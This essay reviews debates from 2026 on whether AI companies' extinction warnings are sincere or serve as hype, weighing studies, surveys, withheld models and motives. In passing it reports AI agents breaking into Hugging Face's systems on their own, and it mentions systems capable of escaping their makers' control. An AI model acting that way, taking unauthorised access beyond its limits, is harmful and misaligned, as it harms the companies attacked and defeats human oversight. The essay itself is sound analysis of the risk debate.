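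The backlash began almost immediately. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", though he signed the White House accord on safety audits later that month. Critics on X described people who warned about AI as a cult, agents of the left, or a front for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, investigated whether the criticism was a campaign. Using AI tools and keyword searches, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, and another targeted METR, the organisation Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. All nine had been around for some time and spiked after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had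 ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that the AI industry funds. Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

The analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation were prominent in the backlash. It is much weaker evidence of coordination, because thousands of people who read the same news on the same day will post about it at once without any plan. Johnston also chose the accounts because they promoted the criticism, so the sample cannot show what share of all critics had ties to the industry. Some prominent critics had no known ties, and a few were left-wing writers who regard talk of extinction as industry hype. To judge whether the backlash was unusually organised, a researcher would need to run the same analysis on the accounts that spread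 Coxon's warning. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups were promoting that side too.

### Four accusations

People who call the warnings a sales pitch may mean several things. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026), for example, accuses AI insiders of promoting the power of their technology, suggests that they are hiding everyday harms such as copyright theft, and raises the suspicion that they want rules that would hurt smaller rivals. He also writes that the existential threat is "very real", so he cannot think the warnings are simply false.

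| Accusation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Customers or investors value AI more after hearing them |
| Warnings distract from present harms | People, newspapers or governments give present harms less attention |
| Warnings lead to rules that favour large firms | The resulting rules burden small firms more |
| Warnings are insincere | Company leaders say something different in private |

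Only the accusation of insincerity is about what the speaker believes. A sincere speaker can still help sell a product, draw attention away from another subject or bring about a bad law.

### Does danger sell?

Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype is the best-known version of the charge that warnings about a technology help advertise it. He introduced the word in 2021, mostly to criticize academics and journalists who took technology companies' boasts at face value. Jones uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism" by people inside the industry. The change matters because the critics Vinsel described spread the hype by mistake and gained little from its effect on sales, whereas an insider with shares may gain a great deal.

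In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) makes the argument without accusing anyone of lying. He quotes Coxon's denial and replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. He writes that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. The enormous sums investors have put into AI make sense only if the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

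This is a plausible account of how an investor might think, but Serazio offers no evidence that anyone did. Customers might equally conclude that a system capable of escaping its makers' control should not have access to their company's accounts. The YouGov survey shows that people can fear AI and still find it useful, but not that fear makes them use it more. Investors paid a high price for Anthropic's shares after reading its long list of catastrophic risks, but they had also read about its revenue, which could explain the price.

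*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how ChatGPT became a sensation. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He identifies four ingredients. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although they were predicting text. Journalists wrote about eerie conversations, such as one in which Microsoft's chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. The press covered competition between companies as a battle. Famous people described AI as either salvation or apocalypse, most visibly in two open letters of 2023. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, though Bareis notes that no company paused. The other compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

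Bareis's study shows that apocalyptic language was part of the excitement, and that newspapers gave a few rich men a lot of space. It cannot show how much of the excitement the language caused, because ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, before either letter appeared. Bareis also defines hype as the promotion of something exaggerated and implausible, so anyone who accepts that label for the warnings has already answered the main question, which is whether they are plausible. He called the catastrophic scenarios highly speculative, and since then AI agents have broken into another company's systems on their own.

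Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why gloomy predictions about AI spread so well in the 2010s. People have a fixed amount of attention and a growing number of things competing for it, so a striking number or a personal threat helps a story spread. In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that computers could take 47 per cent of American jobs, and the figure appeared almost everywhere. In 2014 the Pew Research Center reported experts' views that AI might create as many jobs as it destroyed, but hardly anybody noticed. Governments, consultancies and research institutes then produced their own studies of the future of work. One review covered about 200 reports from 2013 to 2018, two-thirds of them from the last two years of that period.

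Audétat argues that the fear acted as a kind of promise, because it attracted investment and pushed governments to adopt AI strategies. He blames large technology companies for most of the fear. But the 47 per cent figure came from a university, and newspapers spread it because readers wanted to know whether they would lose their jobs. His explanation holds even if companies planned none of this. It also helps explain Coxon's huge audience, since a young man giving up a fortune to warn of human extinction is a far more gripping story than a risk report.

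*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a more ambitious theory. Ordinary hype fades quickly because people soon see whether the product works. Deep hype rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now, and investors can stay excited for years. The promise lasts because it is uncertain what general AI is, when it will arrive and what it will do. On this account, the risk of extinction also helps sustain the hype, since investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can describe an extreme gamble as a duty.

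The theory fits vague talk of a coming superintelligence well, but it fits the warnings of September 2026 less well because several of them had dates. Amodei's forecast about the internet can be checked by September 2027. Hubinger's estimate is harder to check, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would not be proved wrong if people were still alive in ten years. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats the technical feasibility of general AI as doubtful, and the progress of 2026 has made that a much weaker assumption.

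### Models too dangerous to release

Holding back a product is a stronger warning than publishing an essay, and critics have often called it a publicity stunt. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable English, but released only a small version. It said that people might use the full version to mass-produce spam and fake news. Many researchers mocked the decision. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and by August two young researchers at Brown University had built and published a copy of the full version. OpenAI released the full version itself that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

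In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos models to approved organisations because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities. The Mythos model it announced in November is the same underlying system as Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working on computer security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

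| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Mass-produced spam and fake news | Attacks on computer systems, and misuse of biology |
| Who could use the full model at first | OpenAI and a few partners | Organisations that Anthropic approves |
| What the restriction cost in sales | Almost nothing, as OpenAI had no product | Some sales, though Anthropic sells a safeguarded version to everyone |

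Both decisions brought publicity at a useful time. OpenAI created a profit-making arm a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Each company had something to gain, but that does not establish why it acted.

The case for taking the danger seriously is much stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote text that a person could have written, only faster. Security specialists who use Mythos can check for themselves whether it finds real flaws in software. Trump's June order showed that American officials also took the threat seriously. However, neither company gave up enough by restricting its model to provide strong proof of sincerity. It is also hard to infer much from when a company lifts a restriction. If OpenAI released GPT-2 because other people had copied it, that would fit a publicity stunt that had run its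 course, but also honest caution, since there is no point in withholding something that is already public.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The worry is that newspapers and parliaments will discuss runaway machines and neglect biased software, false information and lost privacy.

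In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Its first premise is that such warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and make companies and politicians focus on the future. Its second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose alongside the warnings. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and frightened people. They add that more money for AI could pay for work on both present and future harms. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute,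 which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

The best direct test comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

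Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

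| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
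| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In most of the tests, they did not make people take immediate harm less seriously. In the second experiment, however, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. Still, the article's title is firmer than its results, which the text more carefully describes as no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

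The experiments measured people's opinions immediately after they had read a few headlines. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, draws this distinction and concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Bareis believes that the open letters of 2023 pushed aside questions about who owns AI models and data, but he did not count how often newspapers or legislators discussed those questions before and after the letters. Researchers could make that comparison for September 2026 using the agendas of congressional hearings.

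### Rules that suit the leaders

Suspicion about regulation is easier to assess, because one can look at the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to Amodei deciding what to do about it, because Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares and reportedly telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, since people do not let a company write the rules for its own industry just because its chief executive means well.

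Amodei's essay lends this criticism some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every developer has to slow down equally, the leading company keeps its lead. The costs may also fall more heavily on small companies. If hosting a team of evaluators cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half from a start-up with $40 million. Amodei's proposal applies to frontier companies, so most start-ups would escape this cost, but a small firm trying to reach the frontier would not.

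However, large companies have often fought the rules that these warnings inspired. Bareis describes a California bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, that would have required safety tests and made developers of the largest models liable for catastrophes. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Their opposition suggests that the industry had not spread fear to get such a law. But the companies do not all want the same thing, and a company can oppose a strict law while hoping for a milder one that it helped write.

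### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls all the stories about hidden motives "clearly false". He argues that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried as those with them, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

He has good evidence about the leaders, or at least about Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's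 president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" Amodei is unlikely to have invented his fear to raise the price of shares in Anthropic, which he founded eight years after the 2013 debate.

Coxon's account of his former employers also counts against the charge that the warnings are insincere. He wrote that senior people choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. If so, their public warnings are milder than their real opinions. This is one man's description of private conversations, though Hubinger's reply supports it.

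To support the claim about independent experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. He reports that over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey belongs to a series led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In an earlier round, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Alexander's figure is therefore plausible and may represent only a small rise.

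Critics of the series usually complain that worried people are more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to defend the method, reports that about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted for the 2023 round took part. The invitation did not mention risk, the team paid participants, and 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group. Researchers in industry and in universities each had a median of at least 5 per cent, which supports Alexander's claim that the worry does not depend on working for a company.

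Who chooses to answer can still greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who had come to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their average estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent in the 2023 survey of researchers. Grace's team did much more to avoid this bias, but 85 per cent of the people they contacted did not reply.

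Alexander's comparison is also inexact, because the survey question includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, and sets no ten-year limit. A researcher who answered 10 per cent did not necessarily agree with Hubinger. Experts also disagree about priorities. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the years to 2030, no risk got more than 27 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and concentration of power second. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* listed malicious use of AI among the few threats that could wipe out humanity this century, but judged this unlikely. Even so, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to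 slow or stop frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

Some of the former employees on Alexander's list still have a stake in the subject because they now run or work for organisations that depend on donors who worry about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, are better examples of independence because their reputations did not depend on warning anyone. The third winner, Yann LeCun, says he is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who offer reassurance can also have a commercial interest.

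Alexander answers the accusation of insincerity well, but the other accusations much less well. Amodei's fears in 2013 are not evidence of whether customers find those fears impressive in 2026, whether newspapers neglect other harms, or who would benefit from limits on the rate of progress. Alexander is right that a company that frightens voters may end up with rules it dislikes, but companies sometimes do foolish things, and a warning can help sales even if nobody planned it that way.

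### What a motive can tell us

A person's reasons for saying something do not make it true or false. Coal companies had a commercial motive for doubting the safety of reactors in the 1960s, but the emergency cooling systems really were untested. Motives matter when listeners cannot check a claim themselves and have to rely on the speaker. It then helps to ask how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not.

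Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts with a 10 per cent belief in some danger. A company that gains from sounding powerful would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the listener's belief only to about 11 per cent. An employee who must give up valuable shares to speak out might do so 20 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 4 per cent if it were not, so that warning should raise the belief to about 36 per cent. A selfish motive makes a warning less informative without turning it into evidence of safety.

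This favours Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. But the calculation assumes the employee was picked in advance. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's 5,000 or so employees would resign in alarm even at a safe company, the public should expect about five such resignations, so one departure is weaker evidence than it seems. Hubinger's agreement adds more, because he leads the relevant research and criticised Anthropic while still working there.

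Psychologists have long known that people listen more carefully to someone who appears to speak against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. An AI company's warnings are hard to classify this way because people disagree about whether they help or hurt the company. Hoes and Gilardi varied what their headlines described but did not test the effect of the speaker's interests. Researchers could test this simply by giving all participants the same warning and telling some that it came from a chief executive, others that it came from a former employee without shares, and the rest that it came from a university scientist.

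The best evidence is what people can check without trusting anyone's motives. Jones wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Within weeks, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models were doing a growing share of its research. A prospectus is a legal document and deserves more weight than an essay, but this acknowledgment falls well short of showing that the process will run out of control. Outside researchers also investigated the Hugging Face breach, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI or Amodei to know it happened.

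People can accept all these facts and still doubt that catastrophe is near. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume this will end in superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society. They therefore do not treat doubts about catastrophe as a reason to doubt the technology's power, which is a weakness of many accusations of hype.

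Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on adoption. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before AI can change how it treats patients. The argument is weaker for the danger that Amodei described, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without Hugging Face adopting them. Kapoor and colleagues' answer to this danger is to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Hospitals, banks and software companies can start this work without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.
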